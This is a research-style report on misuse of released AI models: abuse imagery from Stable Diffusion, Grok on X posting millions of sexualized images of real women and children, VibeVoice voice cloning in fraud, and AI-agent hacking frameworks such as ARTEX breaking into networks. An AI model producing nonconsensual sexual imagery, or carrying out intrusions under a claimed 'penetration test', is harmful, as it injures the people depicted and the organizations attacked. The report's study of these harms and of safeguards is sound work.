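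A thousand images are fewer than one in five million of the links. Thiel thought they had probably influenced the model somewhat, but that the model did not depend on them, because an image generator can combine things it has learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Removing the illegal images was necessary, and LAION withdrew the list and, in August 2024, published a cleaned one. But a developer who wants to prevent a model from making such images has to remove much more from the training data.

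Stability AI had already tried something similar with version 2.0, released in November 2022, by filtering sexual images out of the training data. This is a stronger safeguard than filtering the finished pictures, because users cannot switch on an ability the model never learned. Many users disliked the result because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the model had become worse at drawing people. Version 2.1 followed in December with a looser filter.

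Neither version affected the copies of the earlier model that people already had. Users who wanted sexual images had no reason to switch to a model that was bad at making them. Other users had innocent reasons to keep the earlier model. It ran on their computers, and they had collected add-on files that generally do not work with a different version.

Even withdrawing the old model did little to limit access to it. Runway had published version 1.5 in October 2022, and Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it unless they had added safety measures. Runway took its copy off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people put copies back up. Around the end of that year, Hawkins and colleagues found that users were downloading version 1.5 more than 3 million times a month. Most of these users probably meant no harm, but those who did could get the model just as easily.

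Other developers also kept publishing new models. In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a higher-quality open-weight image model. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on the sharing site that the Oxford researchers studied depicted real people. Stability AI could not have prevented this by making its own later models safe.

### Grok on X

xAI's hosted chatbot Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owned at the time, and answers users there in public. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let people alter real photos by asking Grok. Users soon asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results for everyone to see.

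The first measurements of misuse date from two days after launch. In Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimates one nonconsensual image a minute in the posts it observed on December 31. That day Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

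Grok made abuse even easier than Stable Diffusion had. Users did not need a powerful computer or an add-on file. A photo of the victim was often already on X, and a short written request was enough to have it altered. Grok then published the altered image itself, so the user did not have to distribute it.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample. The newspaper and the research group AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), analyzed images they had collected.

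| Estimate by | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 65%, or just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million include some pictures that resemble ordinary holiday photos. None of the estimates establishes how many of the people depicted had consented. Still, they were made separately and all found an enormous number. A fourth analysis, in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), put the rate at about 6,700 an hour over one day in early January, which is reasonably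 consistent with the newspaper's total.

The figure for children is less exact. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging from a picture whether someone is a child adds uncertainty.

### What the restrictions achieved

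X first restricted the feature on January 8, ten days after launch, by limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly. nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it an insult that Grok still allowed the abuse for those willing to pay. On January 14, X added technical limits on digitally undressing people and announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing.

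These limits worked, but they had gaps. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced one-piece bathing suits and leotards. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Images that Grok had already posted were another problem. Of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct addresses even after X had removed the posts, and X could not remove copies that people had saved.

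People misused both Grok and Stable Diffusion almost immediately, but the developers had very different powers to stop it. Within 16 days, xAI and X had blocked most of the public abuse through Grok's account for all users at once. Stability AI still cannot do this on any copy of Stable Diffusion, more than four years after its release. A developer who compared only the first two weeks after each release would have thought Grok far more dangerous. Over several years, an open-weight model that people misuse more slowly may well do more harm, though nobody will be able to count the images.

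A provider that hosts a model can stop its misuse, but only if the provider acts. X and xAI could have switched the feature off on December 31. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women per day before they acted.

### What regulators did

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January, and several countries blocked Grok. The US government did little to interrupt the service while the abuse continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Public pressure and the threat of penalties probably hastened the restrictions, though X did not explain the timing.

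Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on January 12, two days before X's second round of restrictions. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on October 14, with no decision on whether X had broken the law. During the investigation, Ofcom found an unrelated weakness in how X kept children from seeing pornography, and X fixed it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content.

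The law is too slow to stop a two-week burst of abuse, but it can change what companies do before the next one. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. These duties apply to the services where people share images, so they can make it harder to distribute a picture made with Stable Diffusion at home, but they do not prevent anyone from making one. Britain is also banning "nudification" tools, whose main purpose is to undress people in photos. A general image model is much harder to ban on those grounds, since most people use it for something else.

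## Microsoft VibeVoice and fraud with cloned voices

VibeVoice is an open-weight model that turns a written script into a spoken conversation, and it can copy each speaker's voice from a recording. Microsoft published it for research in August 2025 and withdrew much of it less than two weeks later, by which time other people had copies.

A fake recording can humiliate someone, as a fake sexual image can, but criminals mostly use cloned voices to get money. The harm is therefore about as hard to establish as it was for phishing emails.

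### What Microsoft released

Microsoft's researchers wanted to generate podcasts. Earlier systems could read a sentence well but struggled to keep several voices consistent and make the speakers take turns naturally. In *VibeVoice*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. The user supplies a script and a recording of each voice. One part of the model condenses each recording into numbers that capture how the person sounds. A language model then works through the script, generating short pieces of speech in those voices. Copying a new voice takes no fine-tuning, so it is even easier than making a Stable Diffusion add-on of someone's face.

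The model came in two sizes. When 24 listeners rated eight podcasts on a five-point scale, the larger version averaged 3.76, ahead of commercial systems from Google (3.66) and ElevenLabs (3.40). Individual ratings varied so much that these gaps mean little, but the free model was clearly competitive with paid products. The larger version also copied voices more closely than the smaller one, scoring 0.69 against 0.55 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original speaker.

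CosyVoice 2, an older open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 0.68 on the same measure. So VibeVoice probably offered little new to a fraudster who wanted two minutes of cloned speech. Its main advance was in long conversations, which matter much more to podcasters.

Microsoft restricted VibeVoice to research. The model card, which a third party reproduced with its copy of the larger model as *VibeVoice*, rules out imitating a real person without explicit, recorded consent, whether for ransom, for advertising or for satire. It also rules out fake recordings of real events and live voice changing on phone or video calls. Microsoft lists three technical safeguards as well:

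- an audible announcement in every file that AI generated it
- an inaudible watermark that lets others check where a recording came from
- a log of requests, in scrambled form, for detecting patterns of abuse

Microsoft probably could not have logged the requests of people who ran the model on their own computers. The announcement and the watermark also depend on users not modifying the software. Microsoft seems to have recognized this, since its terms for a later VibeVoice model forbid disabling the safeguards.

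Microsoft weakened these restrictions by releasing VibeVoice under the MIT License, a standard software license that lets anyone copy, change and republish the material as long as they keep the license notice.

### The withdrawal

Microsoft released VibeVoice on August 25, 2025, according to the project's public code page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The larger model followed on August 26, according to vibevoice-community (2025), a volunteer project that maintains a copy. The volunteers made their backup on September 4, after Microsoft took down the code page and the models. On September 5, Microsoft restored the page without the code for generating speech and added a notice.

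AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, another copy, dates the removal to September 5 and a backup of the larger model to the day before. The volunteers' dates are more plausible because they explain why people were making backups on September 4. Either way, the full release lasted ten or eleven days.

Microsoft wrote in the notice that it had discovered people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent." It did not specify what they had done, how many people were involved or whether they had harmed anyone. Microsoft's documentation, which survives in a copy titled *VibeVoice-TTS*, has the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" where the installation instructions used to be. This sounds more serious than the notice, but it doesn't identify the misuse either.

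The misuse may not have been fraud. Microsoft's terms also prohibited a comedian from using VibeVoice to imitate a politician, and a company from using a real person's voice in an advertisement without recorded consent. Microsoft's statement is good evidence that people misused VibeVoice within eleven days, but it does not indicate that anyone lost money.

Microsoft may at first have meant to restore the code. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said the page was disabled until the company was confident that such use was no longer possible. In the later version, Microsoft said only that it had removed the code.

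### ElevenLabs in January 2023

ElevenLabs, a startup that sells hosted speech generation, had a similar experience more than two years earlier. It had developed its technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games. In January 2023 it launched a test version that let people upload a few minutes of anyone's voice and type what the voice should say (Fortune, 2023). The service seemed to have opened to everyone over a single weekend and had no safeguards, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

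Users of 4chan immediately began posting clips of celebrities. In one of the two most widely shared, the actress Emma Watson appeared to read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. In the other, President Biden appeared to announce that he was sending troops to Ukraine. Vice first reported the abuse. On Monday, January 30, ElevenLabs thanked its users for a "crazy weekend" and acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases.

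ElevenLabs considered asking for payment details or an ID, having users prove that they owned a voice by reading out a set text, and closing the cloning tool and approving each request by hand, according to Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused*. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company had announced by February 1 that free users could no longer create custom voices, that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and that it would publish a tool for recognizing its own clips. ElevenLabs blamed free anonymous accounts for the malicious clips and, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, claimed that it had always been able to trace a clip to the user who made it.

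Microsoft could do none of this for a copy of VibeVoice on somebody else's computer. But the measures did not end the misuse of ElevenLabs. A payment card helps identify the customer, but it doesn't show whether the customer has consent from the person whose voice they upload. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a clone of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The security company Pindrop concluded that the audio came from ElevenLabs, and Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

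Hosted services still have trouble verifying consent. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning service whose developers withhold the weights and require a live reading from anyone who wants a high-quality clone. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed. The developers admit that nothing else prevents misuse of instant clones.

### How much money people lose

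The latest official figures come from the FBI's 2025 annual report on internet crime, the first to include a section on AI. The bureau received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts all reported losses from internet crime that year at $20.877 billion, so the AI complaints made up about 4% of the total.

The $893 million covers more than cloned voices and faces. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists fake social media profiles and identity documents alongside voice clones and videos of public figures or relatives. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the total came from investment scams. These may involve a cloned celebrity recommending a cryptocurrency, but many need only a fake profile and patient messaging. If no investment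 scam involved cloning, losses from cloning would be at most $261 million, but the real figure could be well above or below that.

The way the FBI collects the data causes both undercounting and overcounting. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the bureau counted complaints that mentioned AI. A man who sent $9,000 to someone who sounded just like his grandson may not mention AI because he never learned that the voice was a clone. Another victim may mistake a good human impersonator for AI, or mention AI because the scammer promised profits from an AI trading program. The FBI itself thinks its figures may be too low, which is plausible because victims are less likely to report a voice as a clone when it is more convincing.

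Individual cases are firmer evidence. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call on which he seemed to see and hear the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. Hong Kong police made the case public in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

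Both the loss and the use of fake voices and images are certain in this case. The employee had distrusted the message, but AI made possible a call that looked like independent confirmation, which even a well-written email could not have provided. However good the fakes were, he could have caught the fraud by phoning the chief financial officer on a number he already knew.

### Live face-swapping in scam operations

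The Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters in the Arup case had prepared their footage in advance from public recordings. Software that swaps faces live is more useful to a scammer, because it lets him answer questions and keep up the deception for months.

Organized groups have used such software. In October 2024 the Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about US$46 million from men in several countries. The group worked from an industrial building and communicated with victims mostly by text message. When a victim asked for a video call, a member appeared with the face of an attractive woman. The same month, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported that sellers were advertising face-swapping software to scam operations in Southeast Asia, often on Telegram.

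The arrests are much better evidence than the advertisements, which may be exaggerated like those for criminal chatbots. But even in the romance case, nobody knows how much of the $46 million depended on the swapped faces. Romance scammers made a good living before the software existed by refusing video calls or hiring people to appear on them. The software probably allowed some scams to continue that would otherwise have failed at the first video call.

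VibeVoice is poorly suited to this kind of fraud because it reads out a prepared script and Microsoft designed it for long recordings. A criminal could more easily use it for a voicemail or a short recorded plea at the start of a call.

### Why investigators rarely know which model was used

The New Hampshire calls were unusually easy to trace. Thousands of people received the same message, so there were recordings to examine, and the voice came from a hosted service that kept records of its users. A typical fraud victim has no recording of the call.

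A recording of a fraudulent call is of limited help in identifying the model that produced the voice. Phone lines remove much of the detail in a voice, including some of the traces that a model leaves. To match a clip to a model, an analyst needs samples from every plausible candidate. There are dozens of candidates, and people have fine-tuned many of them. A watermark would identify the model if the criminal had left it in and somebody checked for it.

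Investigators also have little reason to identify the speech model. A detective who wants to recover $50,000 follows the bank transfers because they may lead to a person, while the model's name can do so only if a provider has records that connect it to an account. Police may learn more when they seize a scammer's computer, but they could easily find several voice programs on it and no record of which one produced the voice in a particular call.

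For this reason, there is no sound way to estimate the harm that VibeVoice caused. Nobody appears to have publicly linked a particular fraud to it. The losses could be zero or many millions of dollars, and the FBI's total doesn't narrow that range because it doesn't separate complaints by model.

Even perfect tracing would not show how much harm the release of VibeVoice added. Suppose criminals used VibeVoice to steal $10 million, but would have stolen $9 million of it anyway with CosyVoice 2 or a hosted service. The release would then have added $1 million in harm, a tenth of the traced amount. To estimate the added harm, investigators would have to know what criminals would have done without VibeVoice, and they can't learn that from recordings.

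### Did the withdrawal achieve anything?

People who favor open release often argue that withdrawing a model is useless once copies exist. VibeVoice is a reasonable test of this argument, although Microsoft only partly withdrew the model.

| Part of VibeVoice | Microsoft's own copy | Copies kept by others |
|---|---|---|
| Code for generating speech | Removed by September 5, 2025 | Available, with new features |
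| Weights of the larger model | Removed in early September 2025 | Available |
| Weights of the smaller model | Still available in August 2026 | Available |

Microsoft removed only the model that copied voices best and the official instructions for running either model. The file list of Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* shows the smaller model's weights on the company's own account almost a year after the withdrawal. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face gave a figure of about 35,100 for this model, apparently its downloads in a month.

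Withdrawal could still slow down unskilled users, who may give up when the official page no longer has instructions, but there is little evidence for this. The volunteers' page has its own installation instructions and a simple interface, so someone who had heard of VibeVoice needed only a web search. One third-party copy of the larger model had 3 downloads in a month, but it was a copy of a copy, and most users may have downloaded the model elsewhere. Testing this would require comparing downloads from all sources before and after September 4, and nobody seems to have published those numbers.

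The withdrawal also did not stop the model's development. The volunteers added code for fine-tuning VibeVoice to new voices and languages, which Microsoft had not provided for this model. The MIT License permitted this. People using VibeVoice honestly also had to rely on strangers for updates, and Microsoft lost any influence it would have had by issuing improved versions.

The withdrawal seems to have had little effect on other developers as a signal of disapproval. In April 2026 another group published the weights of a voice-cloning model. Their *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) urges people who build on the model to consider watermarks and consent checks, which leaves the safeguards to users, as Microsoft largely had.

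The withdrawal probably reduced misuse a little, since some people give up at the first obstacle. Still, it was closer to being useless than to taking VibeVoice back.

### A later model without voice cloning

Microsoft changed its own practice more than it changed anyone else's. On December 3, 2025, it released a smaller VibeVoice model that starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after it receives text. That speed would help a scammer on a live call, but Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* explains that the company left out the part that converts a recording into a voice the model can use. Users get a fixed set of voices, and at first Microsoft asked anyone who needed a different one to contact its team.

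This safeguard seems to have worked better than the September withdrawal. The volunteers added support for the new model within a day, but noted that voice cloning did not work with it. AEmotion Studio describes the 25 voices in its copy as the complete set, because Microsoft has not published the missing part. Somebody may eventually build a replacement, but that takes much more skill than saving a file.

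It also seems to have taken little away from most users, judging by downloads. In July 2026, Hugging Face listed 649,000 downloads for the new model, about 18 times as many as for the older one. The comparison is rough, because the new model is also smaller, faster and officially supported, and automated systems account for some downloads. Still, many people evidently want synthetic speech and don't need it to imitate a particular person.

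Microsoft has since concentrated on the reverse task, turning speech into text. It published a VibeVoice model for this in January 2026. In August, the *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) presented a compressed version for ordinary processors.

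## HexStrike AI, a security tool taken up by attackers

HexStrike AI is an open-source program that lets a language model operate more than 150 existing security-testing tools. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems so that the companies can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. Much of this work consists of repeatedly running a program, reading the result and deciding which program to run next. With HexStrike AI, the tester states a goal and a model such as Claude or GPT takes these steps. According to The Hacker News, the tool's website presents it as a way to speed up authorized tests, paid searches for vulnerabilities and security competitions.

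Microsoft could leave voice cloning out of a later VibeVoice model and still have a useful product, but the developer of a penetration-testing tool can't remove its ability to break into systems, because that is its purpose. A break-in is a test rather than a crime only if the system's owner has permitted it, and the tool can't reliably check whether the user has that permission.

### August and September 2025

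SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the release of HexStrike AI version 6.0 about two weeks before the first report of misuse, which would be around August 19, 2025. On August 26, the software company Citrix disclosed three vulnerabilities in NetScaler, a product line many organizations use for remote access. Attackers were already exploiting the most serious one. In the 12 hours after the disclosure, people on criminal forums discussed using HexStrike AI to find and break into vulnerable NetScaler systems. Check Point, which sells security products, reported these discussions on September 2.

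Check Point's summary, preserved in Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), says attackers were trying out the tool "within hours of its release." In the body of the report, however, Check Point dates the forum posts to the 12 hours after Citrix's disclosure.

The evidence supports the second timing. The posts were about the Citrix vulnerabilities, which Citrix disclosed on August 26, about a week after version 6.0 came out. Both timings could be right only if the tool had come out at almost the same time as the disclosure, which doesn't fit SC Media's dates. The version number also suggests that earlier versions had been available for longer.

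The first reported interest from attackers came about a week after the release of version 6.0, when a valuable target appeared and people looked for a tool to attack it. The timing of GPT-J's misuse also depended on an outside event, as criminals largely ignored the model until ChatGPT prompted their interest.

### Forum claims and confirmed break-ins

Check Point found one post in Russian whose author claimed to have exploited the Citrix vulnerabilities with HexStrike AI. Other people published lists of apparently vulnerable systems that they had found with the tool, and offered them for sale. The lists are somewhat better evidence than the claim because a buyer could check them, but they show only that somebody had searched for targets. Check Point did not confirm any break-ins with HexStrike AI.

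Attackers broke into NetScaler systems through the most serious vulnerability, in some cases before August 26 and so before the forum discussions. These break-ins show that the vulnerability was dangerous, but nobody has shown that HexStrike AI played a part in them.

The most striking number in Check Point's report, an exploitation time of under 10 minutes, is less certain than it looks. In its summary, Check Point reports attackers' claim that the tool cut the time needed to exploit the vulnerabilities from days to under 10 minutes. Later in the report, the company itself writes that a task of days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes," which is a weaker claim because starting a task is much easier than finishing it.

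Some coverage kept these qualifications. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* refers to "alleged threat actors," and The Hacker News wrote that they "claim" to have succeeded. SC Media, however, opened by stating that cybercriminals had used the tool to exploit the vulnerabilities. The machine-written summary in OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) goes further and describes "real-world security breaches," so anyone who counts incidents in that database will count a claim made on a forum as confirmed harm.

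Check Point bears some responsibility for this, because it calls AI-directed attacks "an operational reality" in its conclusion. The company benefits when customers worry about new kinds of attack, which is a reason not to read more into its screenshots than they show, though not a reason to doubt the screenshots themselves.

HexStrike AI's developer, Muhammad Osama, did not answer SC Media's questions. A statement on the project's LinkedIn page said the framework was for defenders and researchers and "not to fuel malicious activity." Osama could have taken the code down, but he could not have removed the copies people already had. The companies providing the models could have banned any attackers' accounts they recognized. In November 2026, Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* still included HexStrike AI among the AI testing frameworks it described.

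### ARTEX

Evidence of harm is much stronger for ARTEX, a similar tool that a developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so the user connects one, then sets a target and an objective. A planning agent (a model that acts through other programs) divides the work into tasks and gives them to other agents.

Attackers had begun using ARTEX by August 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). On October 7, the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which attackers it did not identify had stolen data (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). According to the FBI, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

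Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX the next day, having said that it was meant for authorized tests. By then the project had at least 1,500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Other people kept distributing copies and altered versions. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to anyone on the internet. Some probably belonged to honest testers, and many attackers presumably hid theirs, so the number is a poor measure of how many people misused the tool.

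Nine days after the withdrawal, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda started using ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks in which the tool ran on DeepSeek and another commercial model. Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organizations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of them and continued working inside.

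Nine break-ins in 11 days are serious, but they are less than 5% of the organizations that headlines mentioned. CrowdStrike may have missed others. The company also said the group had carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from any government or victim. Still, CrowdStrike recovered the agents' own records from the attackers' server, which are far better evidence than a forum post.

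Hackers may also have used ARTEX to attack the US government. In November, hackers broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyze public information. The news site CyberScoop confirmed the break-in, but neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed the use of ARTEX when ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) appeared. On December 4, the *New York Times* reported that officials were quite confident the hackers had links to China. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials thought China-linked hackers had likely used ARTEX in recent breaches, including one of an FBI crime database.

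### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is another open-source penetration-testing framework. In November 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky described its use against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Kaspersky did not connect the attacks to a known group, but the attackers' working hours and the Chinese comments in their files suggested that they spoke Chinese.

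People did part of the work in these attacks. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Within three to four days of installing the AI-controlled software, they had taken over the accounts that administer the whole network. Some steps were very quick. For example, spreading to several computers, copying passwords from them and exporting a database took less than an hour in total.

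Kaspersky's case confirms that attackers used CyberStrikeAI inside real networks, but it doesn't show that the tool could have got them in. The attackers paused for two weeks, which accounts for most of the time between the first break-in and the takeover.

### The framework Google found in November 2026

On November 16, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that its researchers had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The framework monitored patches to popular web software, identified the vulnerabilities they fixed, wrote exploits and ran them against unpatched sites, without a person directing each step. Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

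The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Google did not disclose how many organizations the operator had successfully attacked, and some of the AI-written exploits did not work, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Other attack software was on the server too, so the AI framework may not have caused every theft.

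Nobody has publicly identified who built exploit_agent, and there is no sign that its author released it openly. The framework includes a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat" during setup. This reads like a chatbot's instruction to its user, so a model may well have written part of the framework.

| Tool | Author | Openly released? | Users and targets | What is established |
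|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | Muhammad Osama | Yes | Forum users discussing Citrix systems | Interest and claims, but no confirmed break-in |
| ARTEX | "Autumn-27" | Yes, until October 8, 2026; copies remain | Criminals and Chinese-linked groups; banks, ministries and companies | Data theft in South Korea; nine break-ins by Vapor Panda, according to CrowdStrike |
| CyberStrikeAI | Not named in Zorz's account | Yes | Probably Chinese speakers; educational institutions | Use inside networks that people had entered by hand |
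| exploit_agent | Unknown | Apparently not | Unknown operator; mostly French websites | Stolen data on the server; number of victims undisclosed |

### The argument over publishing security tools

Security specialists were arguing about whether to publish attack tools long before language models existed. Supporters of publication think defenders need the tools. A hospital has to try a known attack to find out whether it works on its network, and it usually can't afford to write its own tools. Supporters add that serious attackers would build such tools anyway, so secrecy would mostly hurt defenders. Critics reply that many attackers could not build the tools themselves, and that publication gives these attackers the means to attack.

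exploit_agent supports the first side, since somebody apparently built a capable attack framework without publishing it. If models can now write much of such a framework, building one will keep getting easier, and withholding any particular tool will matter less.

But an attacker who could build a tool may still prefer to download one. The espionage group Vapor Panda presumably has competent programmers, yet it used ARTEX. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets grew when it did. Cisco Talos thinks that the open release and the copies that followed "almost certainly facilitated adoption across different actor groups." This weakens the claim that attackers would have built their own tools. They might have, but later, with some effort, and perhaps with worse results.

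There is less evidence for the critics' main claim, that the tools turn unskilled people into dangerous attackers. The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year, according to Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. That forecast seems plausible, but CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. In the two campaigns with the most public detail, the attackers were skilled. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at important decisions and in one case supplied data from an earlier leak. The users of CyberStrikeAI got into their first network themselves. Security companies write more about state-linked groups than about teenagers, so unskilled users may be more common than these reports suggest.

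The benefits are even harder to measure. Nobody seems to have counted the vulnerabilities that honest testers found and repaired with HexStrike AI or ARTEX. A tally of public incidents will make any security tool look worse than it is, because a successful attack may lead to an FBI alert, while testers report their findings privately and the attacks they prevent never happen.

Choosing which tools to withhold would also be hard. The Hacker News noted that a week before the HexStrike AI story, the security firm Sophos had described attackers misusing Velociraptor, an open-source program for investigating break-ins. A ban on publishing attack tools would not have covered Velociraptor.

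Developers can delay a release or limit who gets access. Both have been tried with models that can build exploits themselves. For example, GLM-5.3 was held back for two weeks before it was published, and Claude Mythos Preview was given to defenders first. These options are more practical for a company than for a programmer working alone under a pseudonym, who has no staff to check whether an applicant really is a penetration tester.

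### What the model's provider can do

Providers of hosted models can still ban attackers who use ARTEX, but must first distinguish them from penetration testers, who send nearly identical requests. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's models, partly because they were cheap and did not noticeably resist when the user described the work as a penetration test. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of models such as V4-Pro, so attackers with enough hardware can run them without an account.

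Attackers can also get around bans by using stolen accounts, as in Anthropic's case of the stolen access key. Matthews reports that Google found criminals stealing and selling access to paid AI services. Some also took over companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems, leaving victims with charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

### Less time to install repairs

When a software company fixes a vulnerability, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. This used to take skill and often days or weeks, which gave customers some time to update, but automation shortens that period.

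The Citrix case illustrates how much a few days can matter. About 28,000 systems were exposed to the most serious vulnerability at first, and nearly 8,000 still were a week later, on September 2, 2025, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* (2025). If the number fell steadily, an attacker who had an exploit ready after a day would have found about 25,000 targets, compared with 8,000 for one who needed the whole week.

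In 2026 attackers came close to that speed. In late August they began exploiting two vulnerabilities in PaperCut's print-management software, which became public later that summer. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a campaign that reached hundreds of organizations, and the monitoring company GreyNoise believes they also used language models to write their exploits. An organization that installs patches once a month would have installed these far too late.

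Attackers were exploiting both the PaperCut and Citrix vulnerabilities before customers could install a repair, so faster repairs would not have helped the earliest victims. But most attacks don't depend on secret vulnerabilities. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale."

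Automation also makes it worthwhile to attack systems that a skilled person would have ignored. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost $140 at ten cents per million. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding systems that security staff neglect, such as supplier portals and old services. The bureau also describes a separate ARTEX campaign that affected customers of a cloud backup service and gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts.

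Once attackers are inside, defenders have little time to respond. Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The agents try hundreds of things that a careful human would not, so monitoring software has a good chance of noticing them, but Cisco Talos warns that people may be too slow to assess the alarm and act on it. Software that blocks suspicious activity automatically can keep up better, and the FBI's alert includes cases where such software stopped attempts to spread through a network.

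## gpt-oss, tested in its most dangerous form before release

The developers of HexStrike AI and ARTEX learned what attackers would do with their tools after publishing them. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, on August 5, 2025. It could not recall the weights after release, so it assumed that malicious actors would fine-tune the models for harm, and it fine-tuned them that way itself beforehand.

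The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-center graphics card. The smaller one has 21 billion weights and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-20b*, so a good home computer can run it. The license lets anyone modify both models and use them commercially.

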